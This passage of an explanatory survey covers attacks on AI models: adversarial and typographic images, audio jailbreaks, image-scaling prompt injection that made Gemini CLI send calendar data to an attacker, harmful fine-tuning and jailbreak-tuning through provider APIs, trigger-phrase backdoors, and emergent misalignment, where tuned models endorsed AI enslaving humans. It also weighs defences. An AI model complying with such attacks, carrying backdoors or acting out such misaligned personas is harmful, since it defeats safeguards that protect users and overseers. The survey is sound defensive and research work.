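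Carlini and colleagues compared the two kinds of input. They tried to make Vicuna, an open chat model trained to avoid toxic language, produce particular toxic words. The better of two text-search methods succeeded in 8% of attempts when it could change 30 tokens. To find out whether the model was robust or the search was weak, they used an older model, GPT-2, to build test cases known to have a working string. The better method solved only 11.1% of these, and 30.6% with ten times as many tokens, so the low rate on Vicuna was poor evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a stronger search would break text models too, and Zou and colleagues published one that did in the same year.

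### Instructions that people can read or hear

The simplest image attack is to write the instruction in the picture, which requires no gradients. In *FigStep* (2023), Gong and colleagues used typeset text inside an image to jailbreak vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. The instruction may come from the customer who sends the photo or from a sticker she didn't notice in the background.

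The way a spoken request is delivered can also influence a model. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) tested spoken requests on two closed models, GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and one open model, Qwen2.5-Omni. The attack used a synthetic voice and combined narrative wording with a chosen speaking style. On one standard set of harmful requests, it succeeded against GPT-4o Realtime 96.33% of the time, compared with 87% for an earlier audio attack, AdvWave. Both attacks had the same budget and number of iterations, so extra attempts don't explain the difference.

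The nine-point rise is better evidence about the new method than the 96% figure, because the older attack already worked most of the time. It is also unclear how much of the success depends on sound, since the same story might work as written text.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares a wider range of attacks on ten open speech models. It classifies them by whether they work through the meaning of the words, the acoustic style, alterations to the signal or the model's internal vectors. Putting a request into a story was effective and took little time. The audio version of Best-of-N exposed the most serious worst-case weaknesses, though a provider would spot its many altered recordings more easily than a single story.

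### Changes that people do not notice

Carlini and colleagues ran the founding experiment on optimised images, using the same kind of target as in their text tests. They had the weights of LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4, which they used to calculate gradients from the output back to the pixels. Each attack started from an image of random noise and ran for up to 500 steps. The attacks succeeded every time on all four models and changed the starting image only slightly.

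The researchers counted a reply as toxic if it contained the target word anywhere, which is a lenient test. But they also found that a harmful opening usually led to more harmful text, as it does after a prefill. An adversarial image can therefore have the same effect as a prefill on a service that doesn't accept one. In one example, a model that had refused to explain how to get away with murder began to give instructions, though the advice was poor.

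The version of Mini GPT-4 with further alignment training was hardly more resistant. Attacking it successfully required an average change of 2.71, measured as total distance between pictures, compared with 2.51 for the other version and only 0.86 for LLaVA. How the builders connected pictures to the language model apparently mattered more than the extra alignment training.

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), by Qi, Huang and colleagues, studied adversarial images as universal jailbreaks, where one picture works with many different requests. In the same year, Bailey and colleagues used the term "image hijacks" for pictures that control a model's behaviour while it is running.

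Later work made universal images more effective. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) optimised a single synthetic image to make a model begin its reply with a phrase of agreement, whatever the request. The image's success rate on a set of harmful requests reached 93% on some models. As in the earlier experiments, the team needed the weights of the models it used to optimise the image.

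### When the person and the model get different pictures

An attacker can also exploit the resizing that happens before an image reaches the encoder. If the software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from every block of 16, a person looking at the original sees mainly the 15 pixels per block that the software will discard. The pixels it keeps can form a different picture, such as one containing written instructions.

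Better resizing methods blend neighbouring pixels, but they often give some pixels more weight than others. An attacker who knows the method can concentrate the changes on the pixels with the most weight. The attacker needs to know about the software around the model but doesn't need access to the weights. Open Source For You's *Trail Of Bits Launches Anamorpher, Open Source Tool Exposing Data-Theft Prompts* traces the idea to a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig in Germany. The attack was first used against older vision systems that accepted only one size of image.

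Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) applied the attack to language models. The security firm used Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, connected to Zapier, a service that links applications. The user uploaded a picture that looked harmless. Resizing the picture revealed instructions that made the assistant send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. By default, the connection approved every tool call without asking the user.

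Trail of Bits also got planted text to Gemini through its web interface and API, and to Genspark, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant on a phone. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so even a careful user would not have seen the version the model received. The firm gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that these products were vulnerable but not how reliably the attack worked.

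An operator can create the same problem while trying to save money. Anthropic advises operators to shrink images before sending them if they don't need the detail, because large ones use more tokens. This is sensible, but if the lamp shop's staff review the original photos while the model receives smaller copies, the staff could miss a planted instruction that appears only in the copies.

### Whether adversarial images carry over to closed models

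An attacker without the weights of a closed model such as Claude or GPT can optimise a picture on open models and then try it on the closed one. Researchers call this a transfer attack. They disagree about how well it works for images, partly because some tried to get the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, while others only tried to make it misidentify what is in the picture.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports the main negative result, from a study of more than 40 open models. The researchers optimised images to make harmful answers more probable, first against single models and then against three groups of eight. Every image worked on the models it was optimised against, including on new requests, but had little or no effect on any other model. Sharing an image encoder or a language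 model made no difference.

Finding a picture that broke eight models at once took about as many steps as finding one that broke a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this may be because there are so many possible pictures. A string of 20 tokens has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible values, while a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. A search could therefore find a picture that exploits a different peculiarity in each of the eight models, none of which a ninth would share.

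Attacks transferred better between closely related models. Among models that had the same starting weights and differed only in some of their later training data, a picture made for one raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model it was made for. A picture made for eight models closely related to a target usually raised the target's score almost to the maximum. An outsider is unlikely to have eight close relatives of a closed model, but someone targeting a product built on open weights might.

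Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation, starting with a simple model whose output is

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the model's internal representation of input x and w converts it into an output. A second model uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two give the same output for every input, so any change to x affects both equally. But if an attacker adds δ to the representation itself, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ.

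For example, let w be (1, 0) and let Q swap the two numbers in a vector. Adding (1, 0) to the representation raises the first model's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first model affects the second, on average, about √(2/(πH)) times as much. When H is 4,096, that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one.

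Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture affects the language model like a change to its representations, because each projector learns its own way of turning pictures into vectors. They found that no two of the models they compared had similar vectors for the same pictures after the projector. When they optimised those vectors directly against the language model, bypassing the encoder and projector, the attack did transfer. Text strings optimised on two vision-language models also transferred, with success rates between 0% and 100% on 14 others.

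The explanation fits the failures well, but real models differ by more than a rotation. The experiments also cover only models with a separate encoder and projector. Rando and colleagues had found no transfer between models that learn from images and text together, so transfer may fail in both designs, though not necessarily for the same reason.

There is some evidence that image attacks can transfer between models. Rahmatullaev and colleagues optimised an image on several models at once and report that it also worked on architectures they had not used. The attack in *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023), by Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, needed access only to the image encoder. It used harmless-looking pictures that the encoder represents like harmful ones, and these broke the safeguards of several models. Many developers reuse public encoders, so an attacker may have access to the encoder even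 when the rest of the model is private. There is much less reason to expect the attack to work against a provider that trains its own encoder and keeps it secret.

The strongest results on closed models come from attacks that change what the model sees in an image. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined failed attacks and found that the alterations looked like uniform noise and that closed models often called the pictures "blurry" or "abstract". Their own attack uses several open encoders to match random crops of the altered picture to a target picture, which builds up recognisable details of the target. They report success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

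*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 test of a more elaborate method on current models. The test used 1,000 pairs of photographs and changed each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255, without access to the target models' weights. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o rated the similarity between a model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture at 0.5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

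By that standard, it succeeded on 61.4% of pairs with GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% with Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The judge probably counted few accidental matches, because the weakest older method scored about 0.1% on a similar set of closed models. Jia and colleagues also tried Li and colleagues' method on those models, and it succeeded on between 22% and 54% of pairs. The drop from 90% doesn't prove that newer models are more robust, because the two studies also used different test conditions.

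| Study | Purpose of the image | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Harmful answers | Open models outside the attacked group | Little or no transfer, except between close relatives |
| Rahmatullaev and colleagues | Harmful answers | Architectures not used to make the image | Some transfer reported |
| Li and colleagues | Description of another picture | GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 | Over 90% |
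| Jia and colleagues | Description of another picture | Five closed models from 2026 | 56% to 81% |

These findings are compatible. Good encoders must detect roughly the same content in a picture, so an alteration that makes several open encoders detect a dog will probably do the same to a closed one. An image that undoes a refusal has to push a particular language model towards compliance, and there is no similar reason for the vectors that do that to be the same across models. Gupta and colleagues' distinction supports this reading, but none of these studies tested it by running both kinds of attack on the same closed models.

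Jia and colleagues' rates therefore don't show how often an altered image would make Claude or GPT answer a forbidden request. The target images were ordinary photographs, so the rates also don't show whether the method could plant an instruction that a model could read. But an attacker can do damage without either. A customer could send the lamp shop a photo of an intact lamp, altered so that the assistant describes it as shattered. A photo of somebody else's broken lamp would be much easier to obtain, so the alteration is mainly useful when the picture also has to look right to a person. The risk is probably greater in content moderation, where a forbidden picture could pass as harmless.

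### Why refusal training on text may not be enough

An image or audio encoder may produce vectors unlike those of any word in the text used for refusal training. So the model may respond differently to a request in a picture or recording than to the same request typed out, even if it can transcribe the request perfectly.

When developers add vision to a language model, they often continue to train it on pictures and descriptions, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that this can unintentionally remove some of its safety training. That can't fully explain why image attacks work, however. Carlini and colleagues' attack succeeded every time on Mini GPT-4, whose builders left the language model's weights unchanged when they added vision. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that models with safety training took about as long to break as models without it.

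Training a model on examples of refusing requests written in images or spoken aloud is a natural defence against legible instructions, because the model can already understand them. This training protects less against optimised images, because an attacker can search for a weakness after training ends. It doesn't help against a picture that makes the model see the wrong object, because describing an object, such as a broken lamp, breaks no rule.

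### What defences have achieved

A provider can slightly alter every incoming picture to try to destroy any carefully tuned pattern in it. Jia and colleagues tested six such alterations against their own attack and against M-Attack-v2, a successor to Li and colleagues' method. The table gives the attacks' average success rates on six closed models, with 100 pairs of pictures per model.

| Treatment before the model receives the picture | M-Attack-v2 (%) | Jia and colleagues' attack (%) |
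|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 85.5 |
| JPEG compression | 55.7 | 80.3 |
| Fewer colour levels | 50.8 | 77.8 |
| Smoothing that preserves edges | 49.5 | 73.7 |
| ComDefend, a trained network that removes alterations | 37.0 | 61.8 |
| Median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood | 34.3 | 60.5 |
| DISCO, another trained network | 29.7 | 58.7 |

JPEG compression, the most familiar treatment, had little effect. The most effective treatment cut the success rate of M-Attack-v2 by more than half but that of the newer attack by less than a third, so the newer attack still worked on most pairs. Stronger filtering would also remove detail that honest users need, such as the small print on a receipt.

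The newer attack's advantage comes partly from optimising each picture under several changes of brightness and colour balance at once, so that it doesn't depend on exact pixel values. Without this step, the attack's success rate with no defence in place fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. An attacker who knows which filter a provider uses could try to include that filter in the optimisation too, so the rates in the table may understate the risk.

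The evidence on training across several kinds of input is less precise. *Jailbreak in pieces* argued for safety training that covers every kind of input but did not test it. Feng and colleagues compared defences for speech models, including further training, separate guard models and methods that need no training. They measured delays and refusals of harmless requests as well as successful attacks. The current defences made models more robust but less useful to ordinary users. A low attack success rate is not enough to recommend a defence, because a model that refused every recording would also have a rate of zero.

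An external classifier can look for harmful text in a picture or transcribe a recording and check the words. This suits legible instructions, but a picture optimised as an attack may contain no words, and a transcript omits the tone and noise that a speech model receives directly. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend detecting whether an image is jailbreaking the model, since they jailbroke every model they attacked with access to its weights. A classifier with its own image encoder could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, though the attacker would have to fool both systems with one picture.

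Resizing attacks have a simpler remedy. Trail of Bits advises providers to limit the dimensions of uploads and not to shrink images. If providers must shrink an image, they should show the user the exact version that the model receives. A classifier should also check that version, because if it checks only the original, it may miss an instruction that appears after resizing.

The firm regards limits on the assistant's actions as the strongest defence. Text in an image shouldn't trigger a sensitive tool call unless the user explicitly confirms it. In the calendar demonstration, a confirmation step would have given the user a chance to stop the email, even though the hidden instruction had reached the model. The lamp shop's staff check on large refunds serves the same purpose, because an employee who looks at the photo can see that a lamp the assistant described as shattered is intact.

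## Fine-tuning through a provider's API

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, unlike a doctored photo or a system prompt. It therefore affects every later request to that copy of the model, although the change isn't visible in the prompt, the settings or the attached files.

### What the customer sends and receives

Suppose the lamp shop has 2,000 old chats in which its staff handled complaints well, and it wants the assistant to answer the same way. It can upload the chats to a fine-tuning API, a service that trains a provider's model further on a customer's data without giving the customer the weights. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI's service worked in 2023. Each example consisted of a system prompt, a user message and the reply the model should learn to give. The only setting the customer could choose was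 the number of epochs, or passes through the data. OpenAI trained a copy of the model on its own machines and gave the customer an address for sending requests to it, while other customers kept using the original.

This is supervised fine-tuning. If example i has system prompt sᵢ, user message uᵢ and reply aᵢ, training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σᵢ log P_M(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ)

Suppose one of the replies is the single token "damage". If the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the example adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the example adds only 0.1. The loss covers only the reply, so the model learns to write like the shop's staff and not like its customers. Some services report the training loss, which can leak useful information because the loss on a text depends on the probability the model gives it.

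In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies requests without replies, along with a grader, a program or another model that scores the replies of the model being trained. That model produces several replies to each request, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable in order to raise the average of r(x, y), the score for reply y to request x, over the model's own replies. The lamp shop might use this to teach the assistant to calculate partial refunds, because a program can check the amount.

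Supervised fine-tuning lets an attacker show the model the exact words of a harmful answer, whereas reinforcement fine-tuning can only strengthen replies that the model already produces some of the time. If the model always refuses and every refusal gets the same score, training has no basis for favoring one reply over another. But a provider that screens uploads can't read the replies used in reinforcement fine-tuning in advance, because the model writes them during training, so the provider has to judge the requests and the grader. A carelessly designed grader can also do harm. One that rewards short chats, for example, may teach the assistant to get rid of customers quickly. The attacks described below all used supervised fine-tuning.

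### The 2023 attacks

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. They then gave it 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and used GPT-4 to score the replies from 1 to 5. They repeated the test with an open model, Llama-2-7b-Chat, and also tried harmless training data, including Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The table gives the percentage of replies that scored 5.

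| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

The starting figures differ because each set of training data came with its own system prompt. The ten-example attack on Llama-2 updated the weights only five times, while the developers of these models had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that safety training makes only surface-level changes. This fits later evidence that refusal depends heavily on a reply's opening words.

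The results for harmless data matter more to most customers, since nobody was trying to weaken the refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget part of its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may work directly against training it to refuse. The second explanation is relevant to Alpaca and Dolly because their examples mostly show an assistant doing what it is told. Both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. On Llama-2, larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally weakened refusals further, so a customer could cause harm by choosing settings poorly.

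*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) also found that fine-tuning made a model more harmful. The reported increase, for GPT-4, was much larger than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the sizes aren't comparable because the test used a different set of 520 harmful requests. OpenAI's filter blocked the harmful training sets but let harmless ones through, and fine-tuning on those raised GPT-4's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

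Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) found no sign that stronger models are harder to attack. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, they trained GPT-4 on 340 harmful requests, with answers written by a weaker open model that had no safeguards. GPT-4 then gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 test requests, up from 6.8% before the training. The 6.8% was four requests, and three of those, such as one for an article promoting gambling, may not have broken OpenAI's rules.

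Zhan and colleagues put the total cost at under $245, most of it for writing the requests and checking the answers. Training cost about $63. The tuned model did almost as well as the original GPT-4 on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. It still refused 6 of 16 more demanding requests, on subjects such as weapons, but complied with all six after a few preparatory turns of conversation. The original kept refusing after the same turns. OpenAI responded by filtering some harmful inputs, but the researchers' own examples still passed at the time of writing.

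### Jailbreak-tuning and later tests

By 2025, OpenAI and Amazon screened the data that customers uploaded for fine-tuning, while Google's Vertex AI service did not. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from FAR.AI, reports that the 2023 attacks no longer worked on the screened services and introduces a stronger method. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning trains a model on forbidden requests paired with answers. Jailbreak-tuning adds the same jailbreak prompt to each request, so the model learns to comply with requests that include it. After training, the attacker uses that prompt again.

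To separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt, the researchers compared untuned models, models tuned on plain harmful examples, and models tuned on harmful examples with added text. They also tried jailbreak prompts on the first two groups. Each training set contained 100 harmful examples. The main tests covered GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, and Claude 3 Haiku. A judge model scored the answers to 60 harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer.

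The most effective prompts create a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse. Jailbreak-tuning with these prompts scored close to the maximum on every model, while GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after training on plain harmful examples. Several strong published jailbreak prompts, used without fine-tuning, scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models, but they were given one attempt per request and some of those methods rely on many. Applying a jailbreak prompt to a model tuned on plain harmful examples had only part of the effect, so neither the prompt nor the harmful data alone explains the result.

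A smaller experiment on GPT-4 compared the effects of different kinds of added text after three epochs of training. It used a lower proportion of harmful examples than the main tests so that training on plain harmful examples would have little effect.

| Text added to the harmful examples | Refusals (%) | Score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 0.03 |
| A phrase unrelated to safety | 67.9 | 0.22 |
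| An instruction to reply in a cipher | 52.9 | 0.20 |
| A jailbreak prompt that sets helpfulness against refusal | 52.1 | 0.36 |
| A request for an ordinary, neutral reply | 39.2 | 0.46 |

Surprisingly, even text with no bearing on safety had an effect. Such a phrase works as a backdoor, a hidden cue that switches on behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show. Security researchers had mostly worried that backdoors make tampering hard to detect, but here the cue also made the model more harmful. Murphy and colleagues don't know why. One possibility is that a cue makes the harmful behaviour easier to train, because the model can learn to comply when the cue is present without unlearning its refusals everywhere else. The effect was inconsistent on two small open models, and in this experiment the neutral request worked better than the jailbreak prompt. The ranking of the methods is therefore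 less certain than the finding that added text matters.

A training job on a closed model cost about $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. Three of the four OpenAI models the team checked kept roughly their original scores on a general knowledge test after jailbreak-tuning. Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any model that customers can fine-tune also releases its "evil twin", with the same abilities and no safeguards. Their evidence for the missing safeguards is strong, but their evidence about harmful abilities is weaker because the judge rated how specific and convincing an answer was, and nobody checked whether it was correct.

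In October 2025, Li, Wang and Li tested OpenAI's service again in *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for about $6 per run and then got harmful answers to between 95.7% and 98.5% of the requests in two standard sets. They made five attempts at each request and counted a success if any reply got the judge's highest score, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. In both 2025 studies, specially prepared training data passed the provider's screening. All these models are now well behind the current ones, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so the figures describe a weakness in how such services worked, not the risk from today's flagship models.

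### Emergent misalignment

A customer who trains a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. The best-known case was first reported in a preprint in February 2025, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) gives a fuller account. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the requests didn't mention security and the assistant always replied with code that contained a security flaw, without comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

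The model also behaved badly when the conversation had nothing to do with code. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested that a user with marital problems hire a hitman. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, sampled many answers, and had GPT-4o rate how harmful each one was. Among coherent answers, about 20% of the tuned model's were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. When the tuned model was GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

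Three control conditions narrow down the cause. A model trained in the same way on secure code didn't show the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce it. A model trained to comply with harmful requests didn't show the same broad misalignment either, and the insecure-code model usually still refused such requests, so emergent misalignment is different from losing the ability to refuse. A third model was trained on the same insecure code, but the user in the training examples asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. That model also seemed normal. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intention behind the assistant's answers matters more than the code itself, because only the original insecure-code model had learned to give people flawed code without telling them.

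A later experiment cast doubt on the third control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational examples, but added similar statements about an educational purpose to the test questions. The model then gave a significant number of misaligned answers. The innocent explanation in the training data apparently tied the misaligned behaviour to a cue more than it prevented it.

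Other teams have reproduced the main result, though not on every model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters on the same insecure and secure code, and the insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) also reproduced the effect on GPT-4o, with the largest change on a test of deception, but reports that it is uncommon in other models. It cites Chua and colleagues, who found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training it on insecure code. According to Betley and colleagues, Chua and colleagues did find it after training the same model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. A model that shows no emergent misalignment after training on one kind of data may therefore still show it after training on another.

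The leading explanation is that different kinds of bad behaviour share internal mechanisms. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into simpler features. Training on tasks such as insecure code strengthened a feature the researchers labelled a "toxic persona", which then became active in response to questions unrelated to code. On this account, writing insecure code is a small part of how a malicious character would behave, and training a model to do it makes the model more likely to behave like that character in general.

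Experiments that intervene on these features are stronger evidence for the explanation than the correlation is. Betley and colleagues cite two studies in which suppressing the relevant internal directions during training substantially reduced misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow fine-tuning shifted the model's internal state in similar ways for training prompts and unrelated test questions. The overlap was moderate to high, so a shared change is probably a large part of the cause but not all of it. A single persona that is either on or off would also not explain why the misbehaviour can depend so much on how a question is worded.

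### What this means for customers who intend no harm

The lamp shop has no reason to train its assistant on insecure code, but it could easily train it on bad advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* tested wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other everyday subjects, with 6,000 questions for each. Fine-tuning on any of these sets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Answers with subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. If the shop's old chats often contain assurances that a damaged lamp is safe to use, fine-tuning on them might also make the assistant misaligned on subjects other than lamps.

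The shop's risk is probably smaller than those experiments suggest, because their training sets contained only errors, most of them written by another language model. Betley and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested data from people, and that wrong human answers produced misalignment mixed with a good deal of incoherence. They also summarize the persona study as finding that emergent misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the training data.

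Dubiński and colleagues show why that threshold is not very reassuring. They fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the eight standard questions. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt told the model to write its answers as Python strings, as it might in a programming task, only 20% insecure code was enough to make 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's misaligned. The ordinary conversations had limited the misaligned behaviour to contexts that resembled the insecure code examples.

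In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the training set, the model answered general questions normally, and its score on a standard test of truthfulness did not fall. It gave no misaligned answers when someone bored on a road trip asked for ideas, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. A lamp shop whose only bad training examples concerned one brand or one kind of fault could get an assistant that passes every general check but gives misaligned answers when a customer mentions that brand or fault.

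An outsider can also hijack a model by putting harmful examples into a customer's fine-tuning data. Murphy and colleagues found that ten harmful examples in a set of 5,000 could be enough to remove almost all refusals from two open models with 8 billion parameters. The shop would mainly have to worry about this if it downloaded a ready-made collection of support chats, since its staff wrote the replies in its own records.

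### What each of the provider's defences can detect

A provider can use defences before training, during it, after it and each time someone uses the tuned model. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks and defences from different stages against each other. Defences designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another, which is a good reason to use defences at several stages.

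The provider can first **screen the training data**. It can read every example and catch openly harmful ones, and the tools for this have improved greatly. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran 100 harmful answers through three public moderation tools, and each flagged between 17% and 27% of them. In 2025, Li, Wang and Li tested three language models as screeners, and the models flagged more than 97% of openly harmful examples. They also found that OpenAI rejected an entire job if it flagged a single example. Screening requires customers to let the provider inspect data that may be private or commercially valuable.

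A screener can read the training examples but can't observe how training on them will change the model's weights. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly weakened refusals, although neither dataset contains anything a screener ought to reject. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples without explicitly harmful content that raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%, and none of the tools they tried flagged them. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes how researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generate sequences of numbers and removed any with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still cause misalignment. Reading the numbers would not reveal this risk, so a provider or customer also needs to know which model produced the data.

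**Mixing in safety examples** means that the provider adds its own examples of harmful requests followed by refusals to the customer's data and trains on everything together. The provider doesn't need to recognise which of the customer's examples are bad. When Qi and colleagues added 50 safety examples to 100 harmful ones, the share of replies with the highest harmfulness score fell from 91.8% to 26.4%, and another 50 reduced it only to 23.0%. With Alpaca, 500 safety examples cut the share from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better. All these results are far worse than the original model's. The lamp shop would gain some protection with little downside, but its model's refusals may still be weakened.

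Safety examples mainly affect situations they resemble. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models could pass the usual tests of misalignment and still fail when a question contained cues from programming. A provider can also limit how much training changes the first few tokens of a reply, where refusals usually begin. Li, Wang and Li tested their attack against this and one other protective training method on three open models, and it still succeeded on 81% to 99% of requests.

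In a related method, inoculation prompting, the trainer adds a statement to the training data that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this exercise, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general trait. Anthropic has used this method in its own training. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, the method removed misalignment on ordinary questions, but a prompt similar in form to the added statement could bring the misalignment back, even if the prompt had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the model had written the training replies itself or when the replies included reasoning.

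**Testing the tuned model** measures behaviour directly, so it can catch damage from harmless-looking data. A provider that gave the Alpaca-trained GPT-3.5 Turbo a few hundred harmful requests would notice the weaker refusals. But a test can find only the behaviour its questions bring out. Refusal tests would mostly miss emergent misalignment, because the insecure-code models usually refuse openly harmful requests. Backdoors are even harder to detect. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they included a particular phrase. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of requests with the phrase. The models that Li, Wang and Li tuned through OpenAI's service answered only about 2% of harmful requests when their cue was absent.

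The provider does have the advantage of holding the training data, so it could build test questions that borrow the format, subjects and recurring phrases of the customer's examples. Dubiński and colleagues found the hidden misalignment this way, by bringing fish into some questions and code into others. None of these studies measured how often such tests would catch a deliberately hidden backdoor, and a long training set contains far more possible cues than anyone could check. An honest customer could run the same tests, and knows better than the provider which parts of its data are unusual.

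**Screening the outputs** is the last defence, and the only one that acts on the actual conversation. The customer's training doesn't change an external classifier's weights, so the classifier can block weapons instructions it recognises, regardless of how the model learned to write them or what cue triggered them. However, researchers in the 2025 studies received harmful answers through the providers' own services, so any output screening running at the time did not stop them. Answers in a cipher are also difficult for a classifier to read. Murphy and colleagues found that replies in ciphers and rarely used languages tended to be of lower quality, but they expect this protection to weaken as models become more capable.

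A classifier can also miss harmful training data of a kind it wasn't built to detect. One of the training sets that produced emergent misalignment consisted of bad advice about extreme sports, including an answer telling a kayaker that a helmet and life jacket weren't strictly necessary. A classifier for weapons or cyberattacks wouldn't flag that answer, and neither would most people who didn't know the kayaker had asked about white water.

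## Open weights

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download them and run or change the model. The developer can't screen the training data, test the tuned model or filter its output, as a provider can when it runs a fine-tuning service on its own machines. Nor can the developer recall the copies if somebody later finds a problem.

The lamp shop might choose an open model so that its customers' photos never leave its own server. The shop would then control everything a provider normally controls, and would have to supply any classifiers and logs itself. Someone who downloads the same model to get weapons instructions will leave out the classifiers and logs.

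### What the weights add to the other routes

A person who holds the weights can choose all of x and y in P_M(next token | x, y) and can alter M. They can also see every activation, meaning the numbers the network computes between its input and its output, which a hosted service doesn't normally return.

An attacker with only API access has to improve a prompt or picture by trial and error. With the weights, they can use the gradient to calculate which changes will help, as Carlini and colleagues did to make the pictures that jailbroke LLaVA and Mini GPT-4. Someone with the weights can also change activations while the model runs, as Kwon did when adding a signal for harm back into a model's reply.

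Someone who has a model's weights can train it on any data, for as long as their hardware allows. A customer of a fine-tuning API, by contrast, can change only a few settings, and the provider can reject their data.

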